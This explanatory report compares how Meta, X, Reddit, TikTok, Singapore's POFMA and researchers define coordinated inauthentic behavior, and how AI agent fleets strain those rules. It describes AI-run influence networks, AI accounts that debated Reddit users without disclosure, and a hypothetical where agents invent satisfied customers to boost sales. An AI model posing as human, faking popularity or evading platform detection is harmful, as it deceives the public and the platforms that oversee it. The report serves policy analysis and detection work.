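# Legal and regulatory definitions of coordinated inauthentic behavior applied to AI agents

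## What is coordinated inauthentic behavior, and why do AI agents complicate it?

Coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) is Meta's term for networks of accounts that work together under false identities to mislead people. In a typical case, a few employees in an office run several hundred accounts posing as voters. The accounts praise a candidate, argue with critics and repost one another to make the candidate seem popular. Every post might be lawful, and even true, but the accounts deceive people about who is posting.

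The term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" came out of Facebook's response to Russian interference in the 2016 US election. A white paper by members of the company's security team, *Information Operations and Facebook* (Weedon, Nuland and Stamos, 2017), used the term "false amplifiers", and the company switched to the present phrase in July 2018. The phrase spread quickly. François and douek (2021), in *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting*, found that TikTok had copied it into its rules without explaining it, and that members of Congress praised Google and Twitter for fighting it although both companies used other names. It later appeared in the EU's 2022 code of practice on disinformation and the Australian technology industry's equivalent (*The discursive function of Meta's Newsroom*).

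### Inauthenticity and coordination

*Hoodwinked* (2020), a study by the think tank Institute for Strategic Dialogue, explains that in Facebook's policy on coordinated inauthentic behavior, "inauthentic" means covert and deliberately misleading, and "coordinated" means that several accounts or pages act together.

A moderator cannot identify inauthentic behavior by reading a post, because inauthenticity concerns the speaker and the audience. Gleicher, then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, wrote in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) that most of what manipulation campaigns share is not provably false and would pass as ordinary political talk if real supporters shared it. Facebook instead acted on three kinds of deceptive conduct: hiding the organization behind a campaign, making the campaign look more popular or trustworthy than it was, and evading enforcement.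 Deciding when ordinary self-promotion becomes deception takes judgment. The legal scholar evelyn douek, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *What Does “Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior” Actually Mean?* (2020), called coordination and authenticity "matters of degree" and warned that people of all sorts would exploit the ambiguity.

Coordination is easier to measure, but it proves little on its own. Rogers and Righetti (2025), in *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Facebook*, started from Facebook pages and groups that had shared links fact-checkers rated as problematic. They traced other accounts that posted the same links at nearly the same moment, then kept only clusters whose members had at least 23 links in common, each posted no more than 60 seconds apart. That left 743 pages and groups in 19 networks. One network was a Czech influence operation made up of anonymous pages that all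 promoted a single source of disinformation. Others belonged to media groups circulating news stories, to gambling advertisers, and to politicians' fans who shared memes.

In both the influence operation and the media groups, every member shared every link. Rogers and Righetti had to look at who ran the pages to tell them apart. Their sample covers one platform and starts from suspect links, so it can't show how common each type is, but one such match is enough to rule out timing as a test of honesty. Crowds can also act in sync without a plan, and *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) treats distinguishing planned from unplanned synchrony as essential to any study of online influence.

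### One controller or many

Definitions differ on whether the same people must control the accounts and whether deception is required. Meta's current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, describes a network of inauthentic accounts, pages or groups "controlled by the same individual or individuals" with the goal of deceiving Meta or its users or evading enforcement. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behaviour*, by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), applies the term to any set of online entities that work together toward a shared goal. These "do not have to be" under the same management, and the definition as worded does not require deception.

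If fifty party members agree to post a slogan at noon, each under their own name, ISD's definition covers them because joint action toward a shared goal is enough. Meta's does not, because nobody controls anyone else's account and every name is real. If the same people hide their membership and pose as undecided voters from their own accounts, they are misleading the public. But no one person controls all the accounts, so Meta's definition fits them badly unless "individuals" can mean a group that acts as one. A consultant who alone runs accounts for fifty invented voters falls under both definitions.

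ISD's definition suits outside researchers, who can see accounts acting together but seldom who controls them. Thiele, Milzner and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing coordinated social media manipulation*, call identifying the people behind a campaign the attribution problem, and note that scholars have paid it little attention. Read literally, ISD's definition also covers newspaper chains, trade unions and fan clubs. In practice, ISD seems to look for deception too, since the investigations it files under the heading are mostly of covert Russian, Chinese and Iranian campaigns.

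Singapore's *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019* defines CIB as any coordinated activity through two or more accounts that aims to mislead users in Singapore about any matter. The Act exempts activity where one person controls all the accounts, as long as none of them is inauthentic or controlled by a bot. Common control can therefore exempt an operator, whereas under Meta's policy it counts against them. An operator who lets a bot control even one account loses the exemption, but the activity is still CIB only if it aims to mislead users.

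### Agents, operators and fleets

A bot is any automated account, such as one that posts the weather every morning, whether or not an AI model runs it. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, such as posting, replying, buying or trading, without anyone approving each step. The operator is the person or organization that deploys the agent and decides its purpose, usually a customer of the company that built the model. Many agents under one operator form a fleet. Accounts or agents are under common control when they have the same operator. A hotel chain that gives each of its 200 hotels an agent is an operator with a fleet under common control, and this arrangement alone deceives no one. If the chain also presents each agent as a real guest, with an invented name, photograph and life story, each of those false identities is a persona.

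Platforms once had good reason to be suspicious when one owner had many accounts. Facebook forbade people to hold multiple accounts. Twitter allowed it but banned accounts that duplicated one another's purpose or inflated one another's posts, according to *The Authenticity Assessment* (Grégoire, 2021), a guide for investigators at the research group EU DisinfoLab. The guide lists signs of a fake network: several pages with the same logo, account names that follow a pattern, posts published through an automation tool, and one account commenting in several unrelated languages. Grégoire cautioned that none of these proves anything alone. Together they were fair evidence in 2021, when few honest people would have shown them all, but they now also fit a retailer's AI customer service agents fairly well.

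Meta sells businesses an AI agent, Business Agent, that answers questions, recommends products, books appointments and closes sales in the customer's own language on WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta (2026) announced in June that more than one million businesses were already using it. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), found that 40 percent of respondents from organizations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier, while the share among smaller organizations stayed at 22 percent. The World Economic Forum gives an estimate of 28.6 million agents in use across enterprises in 2025 and a projection of more than two billion by 2030.

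These figures are for agents, but the rules apply to accounts. Meta's product puts an agent behind an account that the customer knows belongs to a business, and many of the agents in McKinsey's survey write software and don't deal with the public. None of these sources counts lawful companies with hundreds of public-facing accounts. The main reason not to have so many accounts was the cost of staffing them, which is falling. Some honest operators already ran many linked pages, as the media groups on Facebook show.

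AI agents make shared ownership of a network weaker evidence of deception when honest businesses also run fleets of them. Suppose, for illustration, that 900 of every 1,000 networks with one owner are deceptive. A platform that removes all such networks is right nine times in ten. If businesses add 8,000 honest fleets, the same rule is right only one time in ten, even though the deceivers have not changed their methods. Deceivers also benefit from AI agents, because malicious swarms need few staff and can vary their wording. Giglietto, Graham and Righetti (2026) warn in *Navigating Coordination and Inauthentic Behaviour* that generative AI is complicating detection, and they count false positives and the silencing of activists among the dangers of getting it wrong.

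Agents also have a claim to be on the platform that fake voters never had. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that an agent sent to a website exercises, on the user's behalf, an entitlement the user already holds, so a platform should no more refuse the agent than refuse a particular browser. The obvious objection is that platforms may stop users from lending their access to another person. Even if the argument survives that objection, it justifies only one agent standing in for one user. A person entitled to one vote in an online poll does not get a hundred by delegating to a hundred agents. On this view, a fleet of agents may be legitimate and still represent only one person, so the important question is whether other people can tell that it does.

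### Five elements for comparing the rules

Election, consumer and securities law prohibit conduct much like coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) under other names. The definitions can be compared on five elements: identity, origin, popularity, common control and intent.

Identity concerns whether an account accurately shows who holds it. In Singapore, an account is inauthentic if someone other than the apparent holder controls it and the false appearance is meant to mislead. With agents, there is also the question of whether the public must be told that no human is typing. When a bank's agent writes under the bank's name, readers know the bank is speaking but may wrongly assume that a person is writing. Origin is where the operator is based. Meta calls a CIB network foreign interference when the people behind it are in a different country from their audience. An agent that writes like a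 local gives readers no hint that its operator is abroad.

Popularity is the number of independent people who appear to support something. Astroturfing is a paid or centrally run campaign that passes for spontaneous public support. The market counterpart is a wash trade, in which the same owner is on both sides, creating the appearance of activity without any change in ownership. A fleet of AI agents can produce either effect cheaply, and truthfully labeling each agent may not solve the problem if people see only the total number of likes or the volume of trades.

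Rulebooks treat common control of accounts differently. At Meta it is part of the violation, in Singapore it is a condition of an exemption, and in ISD's definition it makes no difference. Meta requires an aim to deceive or evade, Singapore requires an aim to mislead, and some US offenses require scienter, a guilty state of mind such as intent to deceive. These intent tests all rest on the assumption that someone chose the deception. An operator who asks a fleet of AI agents for more sales may not have chosen it if the agents then invent satisfied customers.

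### Who must obey which rules

The rules fall into five bodies, and they do not all bind the same party.

| Body of rules | What it is aimed at | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Platform policies | Fake accounts, spam, deceptive networks | The operator, who accepts the terms by opening an account |
| The EU's Digital Services Act | Systemic risks, a list of society-wide harms | The platform, with the heaviest duties on the largest |
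| Election law | Hidden money, foreign influence, undeclared cooperation with a campaign | Mainly the operator: candidates, donors, groups that pay for political messages |
| Consumer law | Fake reviews, undisclosed paid endorsements | Mainly the operator: the business that sells or promotes |
| Securities law | Wash trades and other false signs of market activity | Mainly the operator: the trader, though brokers and exchanges must watch for abuse |

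Singapore's account restrictions work through the platform, like the EU's act. Under the POFMA statute, the government can order a platform to block inauthentic accounts or bots that have spread a falsehood or engaged in CIB, according to the POFMA Office's *Tabulation of POFMA cases and actions*.

The evidence available depends partly on whom a rule binds. A platform can often establish common control by comparing logins, devices and payment details, but it has to guess at intent. The operator knows what its agents are for but has an incentive to describe their purpose favorably. Penalties also differ, since an operator can lose its accounts for breaking a platform's policy but can be fined or prosecuted for breaking securities law.

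One company can face several of these sets of rules at once. If a trading app's agents buy and sell a stock among themselves, post glowing reviews of the app and pose as voters for a candidate who promises lighter regulation, the company could be liable under securities, consumer and election law and could breach the platform's terms. The Digital Services Act places its duties on the platform that hosts the posts, not on the company.

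## How does Meta define coordinated inauthentic behavior?

Meta bans coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) under *Inauthentic Behavior*, a broader policy in its *Community Standards*. The standards apply to Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and Threads. WhatsApp, where businesses can also run Meta's AI agent, is not on that list.

### The current policy

The basic offense is inauthentic behavior. Meta forbids people to create or use inauthentic "assets" (accounts, Pages, Groups and the like) to deceive Meta or its users about the identity or origin of an audience or of the entity the assets represent, to get around other rules, or to abuse the reporting system in order to harass or silence someone. Claiming to use such assets is also a violation, so a firm that advertises a network of fake commenters breaks the rule even if it has no network.

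Meta's policy does not define what makes an asset inauthentic. An account in the name of an invented person is clearly inauthentic, but a shop's Page that an AI agent runs under the shop's real name probably isn't, because the policy does not treat automation by itself as a violation.

Meta reserves the term coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) for "particularly sophisticated" inauthentic behavior in which false identities are central and the operators "use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic". Networks that Meta removed in 2026 used proxy servers to hide their location and registered accounts with phone numbers from the country where a persona supposedly lived. One network created Pages months in advance and posted ordinary news on them before switching to election content.

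The word "or" in that definition weakens it. Almost anyone who makes a fake profile wants it to appear authentic, so on a literal reading the requirement about methods adds little to the requirement of a false identity. Only the phrase "particularly sophisticated" then separates CIB from the lesser offense, and Meta gives no threshold for it. Building a persona with matching photos, videos and a life story once took skill and many hours. A cheap AI tool can now produce one, so it is unclear whether Meta should still count it as sophisticated.

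The clause on foreign interference covers CIB aimed at an audience in another country. Whether it applies depends on where the operators are, not on where an AI agent's servers are or which country's company built the model.

When Meta finds a network, it removes the fake accounts, Pages and Groups directly involved. If the operators have infiltrated a genuine community, Meta may remove the operators but leave the community up.

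### How the definition changed

Facebook (2018) introduced the term on July 31, 2018, when it removed 32 Pages and accounts and linked them to protests planned in Washington the following week. The company has since rewritten the definition several times, and each version has covered a somewhat different set of networks.

| Date | What made a network CIB |
|---|---|
| July 2018 | Accounts mislead others about who they are or what they are doing |
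| October 2019 | Several assets work in concert to mislead, and fake accounts are central |
| Between April 2022 and November 2024 | Fake accounts are central, and the operators use adversarial methods, pursue strategic objectives and mainly seek to manipulate public debate |
| Probably 2025, and no later than March 2026 | False identities are central, and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic |

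The 2019 version came with a scale of penalties. Gleicher explained that Facebook would treat someone boosting their own posts in their own country differently from a foreign government running a campaign. For a domestic campaign built on fake accounts, Facebook would remove every account directly involved, including the real ones. For a foreign campaign, or a government's campaign against its own citizens, it would also remove everything else the responsible people and organizations had on the platform. It would permanently ban any organization that existed mainly to run manipulation campaigns. Ordinary inauthentic behavior, such as spam or fake engagement for profit, could lead to anything from a warning to removal.

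A year later, in *Inauthentic Behavior Report*, Gleicher distinguished CIB from ordinary inauthentic behavior by motive. CIB hid who was behind an operation in order to manipulate public debate, while ordinary inauthentic behavior was meant to gain wider distribution, often for money. The two could look alike because spammers used American political topics to draw people to pages full of ads.

The next rewrite, probably made between April 2022 and November 2024, put that motive into the definition. Its text refers to Meta's quarterly threat reports, and the earliest listed by Meta (2026) is from April 2022. A later edit replaced "Facebook" with "our services", which fits November 2024, when Facebook's *Community Standards* (2024) became the single page of rules for all four apps.

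Two other changes from that period matter for AI agents. The 2019 text required only that assets work "in concert", so accounts belonging to different people could qualify. The newer text describes a network under the control of the same individual or individuals. Agents with unconnected operators that drift into acting together fit the old wording better than the new. Meta also removed a line that barred people from using multiple Facebook accounts, so holding many accounts now breaches this particular policy only if the accounts are inauthentic and serve a forbidden purpose.

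Meta's latest change to the definition replaced "inauthentic accounts" with "false identities" and deleted the public-debate test. It also removed government interference as a separate category, although a government that poses as ordinary citizens at home still commits CIB. The British edition of the policy, *Inauthentic behaviour*, had the new wording by March 2026. The change most likely dates from 2025, because Meta stopped calling its threat reports quarterly in the same edit and stopped publishing them every quarter that year.

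Without the public-debate test, the definition covers much ordinary fraud. Meta reported in August 2026 that it had removed 5,000 Instagram accounts, run from Uganda, that impersonated charities to collect donations. False identities were central to the scheme and the accounts were built to look genuine, but Meta classified the case as fraud and scams. Motive still seems to decide which label a network gets, even though it is no longer part of the rule. Meta's security page also still uses the older definition, which describes CIB as an effort "to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal" with fake accounts at the center.

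### What happened to the rule on popularity

Meta's latest change to the policy removed its ban on using inauthentic assets to mislead people about how popular something was or who owned or controlled an asset. It also removed the specific tactics the policy had named, including delivering large amounts of fake engagement designed to look real.

Meta did not move the popularity rule to its spam standard, at least not in its old form. *Spam* bans buying, selling or trading likes, shares and follows. It also bans posting or engaging at very high frequency, whether by hand or automatically, and allows restrictions at lower frequencies if there are other signs of spam or inauthenticity. It has no clause on networks that fake popularity. It expressly permits cross-promotion as long as no payment to a third party triggers it, and an operator whose fifty agents like one another's posts at a modest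 pace makes no such payment.

Parts of the old rule remain elsewhere in Meta's policies. Meta still forbids advertisers to use inauthentic assets to deceive people about the popularity or purpose of their content. Under its feed rules, Meta reduces the reach of anyone who sets up many seemingly independent Pages to share the same material at high rates, a much lighter penalty than removing the accounts. Engadget's *Meta finally acknowledges that Facebook has a major spam problem* reports that Meta also announced measures in 2025 against what it called "spam networks that coordinate fake engagement", including making the networks' comments less visible and removing Pages meant to inflate reach.

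The main policy may still apply to a fake crowd, since it covers deception about the "identity, or origin of an audience", and a crowd of invented followers has a false identity. But that argument depends on the followers being inauthentic, and the old popularity clause also required inauthentic assets. Neither would apply to a fleet that pushes a product to the top of a comment thread if every agent in it carries a truthful label. The deletion removes the clearest basis for acting against a disguised fleet whose main deception is its size.

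Meta's definition used to address concealed control directly, in an ownership clause since deleted. If a company ran forty local news Pages with real staff and real stories but hid that they had one owner, Meta would now have to argue that a hidden owner amounts to a false identity and that the Pages are inauthentic.

### Networks of real people

The CIB policy does not easily apply to people who organize under their own names. Facebook addressed that gap in September 2021 with a policy on "coordinated social harm". In *Removing New Types of Harmful Networks*, Gleicher (2021) described its targets as networks of mainly authentic users who organize to systematically break the platform's rules and cause harm on or off the platform. He argued that a tightly organized group can do far more damage than its individual posts would suggest. The policy therefore let Facebook reduce the reach of the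 group's core accounts or disable them.

Facebook first used the policy against people associated with Querdenken, a German movement opposed to COVID-19 restrictions. The group had used real and duplicate accounts to post health misinformation, hate speech and incitement to violence, and Facebook had repeatedly taken down individual posts. Under the policy, Facebook removed fewer than 150 accounts and Pages (The Nation Thailand, *Facebook announces new policy against coordinated social harm*, 2021) and blocked links to the group's websites, but it did not ban Querdenken content in general.

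Cliff Lampe, a University of Michigan professor, welcomed the move, comparing the removal of accounts one at a time to squashing cockroaches, because there were always more (University of Michigan School of Information, *Lampe lauds Facebook’s removal of misinformation account network*, 2021). But evelyn douek was warier, saying in Reuters' *Facebook cracks down on harmful real networks using playbook against fakes* (2021) that problematic behavior often looks "very close to social movements" and that people's definitions of harm can be "subjective and nebulous". David Agranovich, Facebook's threat disruption director, acknowledged the difficulty. SpaceDaily quoted Agranovich on the need to distinguish people who "organically come together" for social change from networks that cause harm.

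Meta then split the idea into narrower offenses. In December 2021, it reported its first removals for brigading, in which people work together to harass or silence others through mass posting or commenting, and for mass reporting, in which they work together to abuse complaint tools to get someone's content taken down (Meta, 2021). By the second quarter of 2022, according to ITPro's *Meta clamps down on South Asian cyber espionage operations involving Facebook*, it was also removing "coordinated violating networks", a label that seems to have replaced "coordinated social harm".

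These offenses could apply to AI agents that disclose they are AI. If a hundred truthfully labeled agents flood a journalist's page with hostile comments, the CIB rule doesn't fit because they deceive nobody, but their operators are working together to silence someone. The 2021 policy depends on repeated violations of the content rules, so it doesn't cover a fleet that breaks no other rule, however closely its agents coordinate.

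### AI in the 2026 threat reports

Meta now publishes its threat reports twice a year. The first of 2026, the *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), appeared on March 11, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). It continued to widen the series beyond CIB to other serious threats. The second, Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), came out in August. By then Meta could identify some form of generative AI in every CIB network it described, from a single profile photo to automated production of text, images and video. Meta considered this a significant shift from a year earlier, when mainly the best-funded operations had used such tools.

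One Russian network made up a think tank, the "International Burke Institute", and staffed it with fictitious analysts and journalists. The network used AI to create their portraits and videos of them speaking to the camera, and it posted research papers by invented authors on real academic hosting sites. Its Pages and its Instagram accounts had only about 200 followers each.

A commercial operation in Israel automated more of its work. Its software used an AI company's API to generate comments suited to each post. Clusters of fake accounts then published the comments on posts by the network's main accounts, which posed as local news outlets, religious organizations and activists, so that the platform would show those accounts to more people. The operators called this arrangement "Mother-Child". Meta believes they worked for several clients, because the themes ranged from French municipal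 elections to party politics in Togo and Gabon. It removed 215 Facebook accounts, four Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts. About 248,000 accounts followed the network's Instagram accounts, but Meta did not estimate how many were real people.

Because the software wrote a fresh comment each time, a search for repeated text would have found little. Rogers and Righetti's method, which looks for accounts that share identical links within seconds, would also have worked poorly. Meta still concluded that behavioral detection works, saying it had found the year's networks through behavioral signals, technical indicators and analysis of the links among accounts, and that operators find it hard to hide all of these even with AI. One network based in Ukraine and Bulgaria was exposed partly because different accounts published identical messages in very quick succession.

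The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the report covers only networks that someone caught and so can't show how many went unnoticed. Meta also had help finding at least one of them, the fake think tank, which it began investigating after OpenAI shared information. The details of the cases support the conclusion better. Operators with convincing AI content still had to obtain accounts and hide their internet addresses, and each of those steps can leave traces. Some were careful, though, including an Iranian network that kept separate devices for each of its brands.

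Meta had not yet seen criminals or influence operators make extensive use of AI agents that plan and carry out tasks on their own, but it expected its present advantage would probably not last.

### Criticism of the category

Researchers have complained that the term is vague almost since Facebook introduced it. *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020) asked how many organized accounts it takes before coordination becomes meaningful, and no version of Meta's policy has given a number. It also pointed out that activists are often both coordinated and authentic, and that one fake account can be inauthentic without coordinating with anyone. Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2024), who surveyed 125 papers in *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, attributed the problem to platforms writing definitions in response to immediate pressures,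 with less attention to theoretical soundness. The history of Meta's wording fits this explanation fairly well.

Another objection is that Meta writes the rule, investigates violations and judges them. Under the 2019 update, staff enforced the ban on ordinary inauthentic behavior through internally approved protocols. Under the current policy, enforcement against CIB requires additional information or context, but the policy does not specify what kind. Meta promises to publish its findings "whenever possible" and warns that its reports do not cover everything it does under the policy. Outsiders can therefore study the networks Meta chose to announce, but they have no list of those it examined and left alone, which they would need to test for selective enforcement.

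Meta usually replies that it judges behavior and ignores content. Its removals give this some support. The August 2026 cases include a network that promoted support for Ukraine's military alongside several that attacked Ukraine. Meta has traced CIB networks to 81 countries, led by Russia with 53 networks, Iran with 41 and China with 14. Those totals could reflect where manipulation comes from or where Meta's investigators look hardest, and the published data isn't enough to tell which. Meta releases technical indicators from the networks it removes, so other researchers can check some of its attributions.

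The reply fits the CIB definition better than it fits the related rules. Coordinated social harm begins with posts that break content rules, so the case against people depends partly on what they say. The *Inauthentic Behavior* policy also restricts governments that have imposed lasting blocks on social media. Their official departments and embassies may not use Meta's services to deny violent events in an attack on another state's territory. Meta prohibits such a denial because of what it claims, even when an embassy posts it under its own name.

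## What do X, Reddit and TikTok allow automated accounts to do?

X, Reddit and TikTok all allow automated accounts under certain conditions. Unlike Meta, X and Reddit regulate automation directly, so a bot that deceives nobody can still break their rules by lacking a label or accessing the platform through a method it doesn't allow. TikTok mostly bans particular uses of automation, such as running accounts in bulk.

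### X's limits on multiple accounts

X's *Authenticity* (2025), the company's policy on fake accounts and spam, requires every account to be transparent about its "source, identity, and popularity". Meta's main policy no longer includes a general rule on popularity.

X allows pseudonymous accounts and labeled parodies, and it bans a manufactured identity only when someone uses it for "disruptive or deceptive behavior". An AI-generated profile photo breaks the rule if it is meant to deceive people, not merely because AI made it.

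X lets a user run up to ten accounts if they serve "different, non-duplicative purposes". The accounts may not post substantially similar content, except in translation, and they may not engage with the same posts, vote in the same polls or boost one another. These rules apply even if the user is open about owning the accounts. Fifty truthfully labeled agents that like one another's posts at a modest pace might comply with Meta's rules, but they would break X's.

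X's ten-account limit can conflict with its own examples of acceptable use, which include a business with several locations and a social media manager who runs accounts for clients. A hotel chain with an account for each of its 200 hotels matches the first example, but if the company itself runs all 200, it is 190 over the limit. The policy does not specify which provision takes precedence, or whether the limit applies to each company or each employee. When X finds a violation involving several accounts, it may ask the owner which one to keep and suspend the rest.

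X also permits "authentically coordinating with others" to support or oppose a cause. Party members may therefore all post a slogan at noon under their own names. If they also agree to like and repost one another's posts, they violate a separate ban on coordinating to exchange engagement, even if their support is sincere. X does not define "authentically", so it is unclear whether a supporter who has an AI agent do the posting is still coordinating authentically.

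### X's conditions for bots

X accepts many ordinary bots, including accounts that post news, weather, sports scores or earthquake alerts. One operator may run separate accounts for separate cities. In its guidance for developers, X requires an operator to do three things:

- turn on an "Automated" label on the bot's profile
- state in the bio that the account is a bot and who operates it
- link the bot to an account that a human manages

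X's *Automation rules* (2026), last updated in April, do not mention the label, so an operator who reads only that page could miss it.

The strictest conditions concern contact with other users. A bot may reply only to people who engaged with it first, for instance by mentioning it or answering one of its posts. Following the account or using a keyword that the bot searches for does not count. The bot may send one reply per interaction and must stop when asked. It may repost material for information or entertainment but may never like a post automatically.

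X also requires written approval in advance for AI-generated replies. A shop whose AI agent answers customers in public needs this approval even if every customer wrote first. A bot that sends a fixed reply generally doesn't need it unless the bot is part of a brand's or publisher's auto-response campaign. Even approved AI bots may not pose as humans.

X requires all automation to go through its official API, the interface that lets outside software read and post. Scripting the website can lead to permanent suspension. A common kind of AI agent, which opens a browser and clicks and types as a person would, therefore breaks X's rules even if it is labeled and posts nothing misleading. The rule is easier for X to enforce than a test of deception, because X doesn't have to work out what the operator intended. X also reserves the right to audit developers once a year.

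### Bier's warning and X's enforcement

In February 2026, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced stronger detection of automation and spam. According to the technology site PiunikaWeb, he warned that X could suspend accounts that no human was operating by tapping on a screen, along with associated accounts. Taken literally, this would ban the weather bots that X's rules invite developers to build. X updated its rules two months later and still allows those bots, so Bier's warning was probably aimed at software that imitates a person using the app. Labeled bots on the official API seem to be safe, though only the written rules support that reading.

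Bier's mention of associated accounts matters more for fleets. The *Authenticity* policy lets X suspend a holder's other accounts if it believes they are being used to evade an earlier suspension. Bier's warning seems broader, since X would suspend the other accounts at the same time as the first, and a company could lose a whole fleet over one badly configured agent.

In July, Bier, X's head of product, said that AI engagement "without a human in the loop" ran counter to X's mission, according to Search Engine Journal, which also reported that X had removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to automate replies. But X's rules allow approved AI reply bots, which also have no human in the loop, and describe them as offering "timely assistance". The written rules therefore permit a business to automate customer service on X, although Bier objects to the practice in principle.

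X's detection also catches honest users. Roboin's *A summary of the X account ban wave in March 2026* (2026) reports that X suspended a large number of accounts in mid-March, and that Bier blamed a spam filter for wrongly tagging legitimate ones. Users on Reddit and X, cited by PiunikaWeb, described vague notices and instant rejections of their appeals, and one reported losing an account with 249,000 followers for more than four months. These complaints suggest that a wrongly suspended operator may struggle to get a hearing, though they can't show how often X suspends accounts by mistake.

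In August 2026 X took down a network that it said had 200,000 accounts, a total that, like the 42,000 in July, is X's own count. Outsiders can read an account's label and bio while it is up and can see when it is gone, but they can't confirm from public posts that one operator ran 200,000 accounts. X's rules also don't provide for a public list of approved AI bots, so a user who sees an AI bot's reply can't check whether X approved the bot.

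### Reddit's labels and human checks

Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, set out its scheme for automated accounts on March 25, 2026, in a post titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". In April 2025, University of Zurich researchers had published the results of an experiment in which AI accounts debated Reddit users who did not know they were talking to bots. Social Media Today reported that the bots were more persuasive than humans and that the backlash led Reddit to promise more labeling.

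Reddit now puts an [App] label on permitted automated accounts. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) describes two versions, "Developer Platform App" for software built on Reddit's own tools and "App" for other automated accounts that Reddit has identified or that developers have registered. According to that article, the label appears on the account's profile from March 31, replacing an earlier label on the content, but Social Media Today describes it as part of the username. Readers will often miss the label if they have to open a profile to find it.

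The label applies to whole accounts rather than individual posts. PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026), the most detailed report on the scheme, gives the example of a volunteer moderator who uses a script for repetitive chores, whose account could get the label even if they wrote every comment by hand. Reddit advises keeping automation and personal use in separate accounts, so a second account there can be a sign of good conduct.

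An unlabeled account that behaves like software may have to prove that a person is behind it. Huffman named "web agents" as one possible trigger and said that checks would be rare. Accounts that fail may face restrictions. Reddit was considering three kinds of check:

- **Passkeys**, which ask someone to perform a physical action on a device, such as a fingerprint scan.
- **Third-party biometric services**, such as World ID, which can show that an account belongs to a distinct individual without revealing a name.
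- **Government ID**, handled by a third party, only where the law requires it. Huffman gave the UK and Australia as examples and called this the least preferred option.

A passkey shows that a human was probably present, but not that a different human was present each time. One employee could approve fifty accounts in an afternoon. Only a check that ties each account to a distinct person would help much against large numbers of fake accounts voting on posts, but such checks worry privacy-minded users. Several people who replied to Huffman threatened to leave if Reddit ever made ID checks mandatory.

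Reddit's scheme deliberately leaves out AI-written text posted by people. Huffman declined to set a sitewide rule on such text, calling it "part of how people will communicate in the future (albeit annoying)", and left each community to set its own standards. A person who pastes fifty AI-written comments into Reddit passes the human check and the comments carry no label, while an agent that posts the same comments needs one. The check concerns who operates the account. It does not establish who wrote the comments, whose interests they serve or whether the same person is arguing from other accounts.

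Reddit also plans to use reports from users, including informal comments that call out a suspected bot. Users may spot things that software misses, but a hostile group could report people whose views it dislikes and force them through a check. PPC Land found no specific safeguard against this in Huffman's post. Users may also have less evidence to judge by now. Moderators complained in January 2025 that bot farms were using a new privacy setting to hide their posting histories.

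Reddit removes about 100,000 accounts a day, often before anyone sees them. PPC Land first presented the figure as a sign of the problem's scale, then added a correction saying it reflected a long-standing operation, not an increase in removals. The figure doesn't show how many bots remain, how many accounts were removed by mistake, or how many of the removed accounts used AI.

In August, The Next Web (2026) reported that Reddit was further restricting public access to its API and requiring third-party apps to move to its Developer Platform. This gives Reddit more control over permitted bots. It could also lead operators who can't or won't move to the platform to use browser-based agents, which are harder to tell from people.

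### TikTok's rules on influence and fake engagement

TikTok now has a definition of its own. Brie Pegum, a TikTok product executive, explained in *How TikTok counters deceptive behaviour* (2024) that the company bans "covert influence operations", meaning networks of accounts that work together to mislead people or TikTok's systems and to influence public discussion of important social issues. Investigators look for evidence of three things:

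1. The accounts are coordinating. They may have the same operator, use the same devices or work together to spread the same narrative.
2. They are misleading users or TikTok's systems, for example by hiding their location or using fake personas.
3. They are trying to manipulate public debate, for example about an election or a war.

TikTok treats common control as one of several signs of coordination, whereas Meta makes it part of the definition. Separately owned agents that work together to spread one narrative could therefore qualify under TikTok's policy. TikTok also keeps the public-debate test that Meta has dropped. A consultant who runs fifty accounts posing as voters meets all three of TikTok's criteria, but fifty accounts posing as diners to praise a restaurant would fail the public-debate test.

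The restaurant campaign would still break other TikTok rules. Pegum listed bans on fake personas with "a demonstrated intent to mislead", on manipulating engagement signals, and on using automation to register or operate accounts in bulk. The ban on bulk automation is the most important for a lawful fleet because it applies whether or not the accounts deceive anyone. Pegum did not say how many accounts count as "in bulk". People who openly campaign together for a cause do not break the rules.

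Influence operations make up a tiny share of what TikTok removes. In 2024, up to early December, it disrupted more than 40 new networks and removed over 70,000 accounts under its policy on influence operations, including accounts trying to return after earlier removals. In the first half of that year, it blocked more than 700 million fake accounts at registration. Small networks are much harder to find. One group of 42 accounts aimed at German politics coordinated through a messaging service outside TikTok, so TikTok's own data would not show the coordination.

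TikTok's current community guidelines took effect on September 24, 2026. They appear to keep an earlier ban on accounts that "mislead or try to manipulate our platform" and on the sale of services that artificially boost engagement. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to platform terms, recorded that ban in July, and its page *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Influence Operations Prohibition* lists substantive changes only to the rules on regulated goods. The list could be incomplete because an AI model writes the service's summaries.

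Social Media Today quoted TikTok's 2025 guidelines as banning "automation tools, scripts, or other tricks designed to bypass our systems". The ban probably carried over as well. Its wording leaves room for automation that doesn't bypass TikTok's systems, such as a tool that posts a shop's videos on schedule.

The September guidelines also require a label on content that uses AI or editing to depict people or scenes realistically, and a disclosure on posts that promote a product or business. Both rules apply to content, so an AI-generated video of a smiling customer needs a label, but the labeling rule does not fit an agent that types friendly comments under other people's videos.

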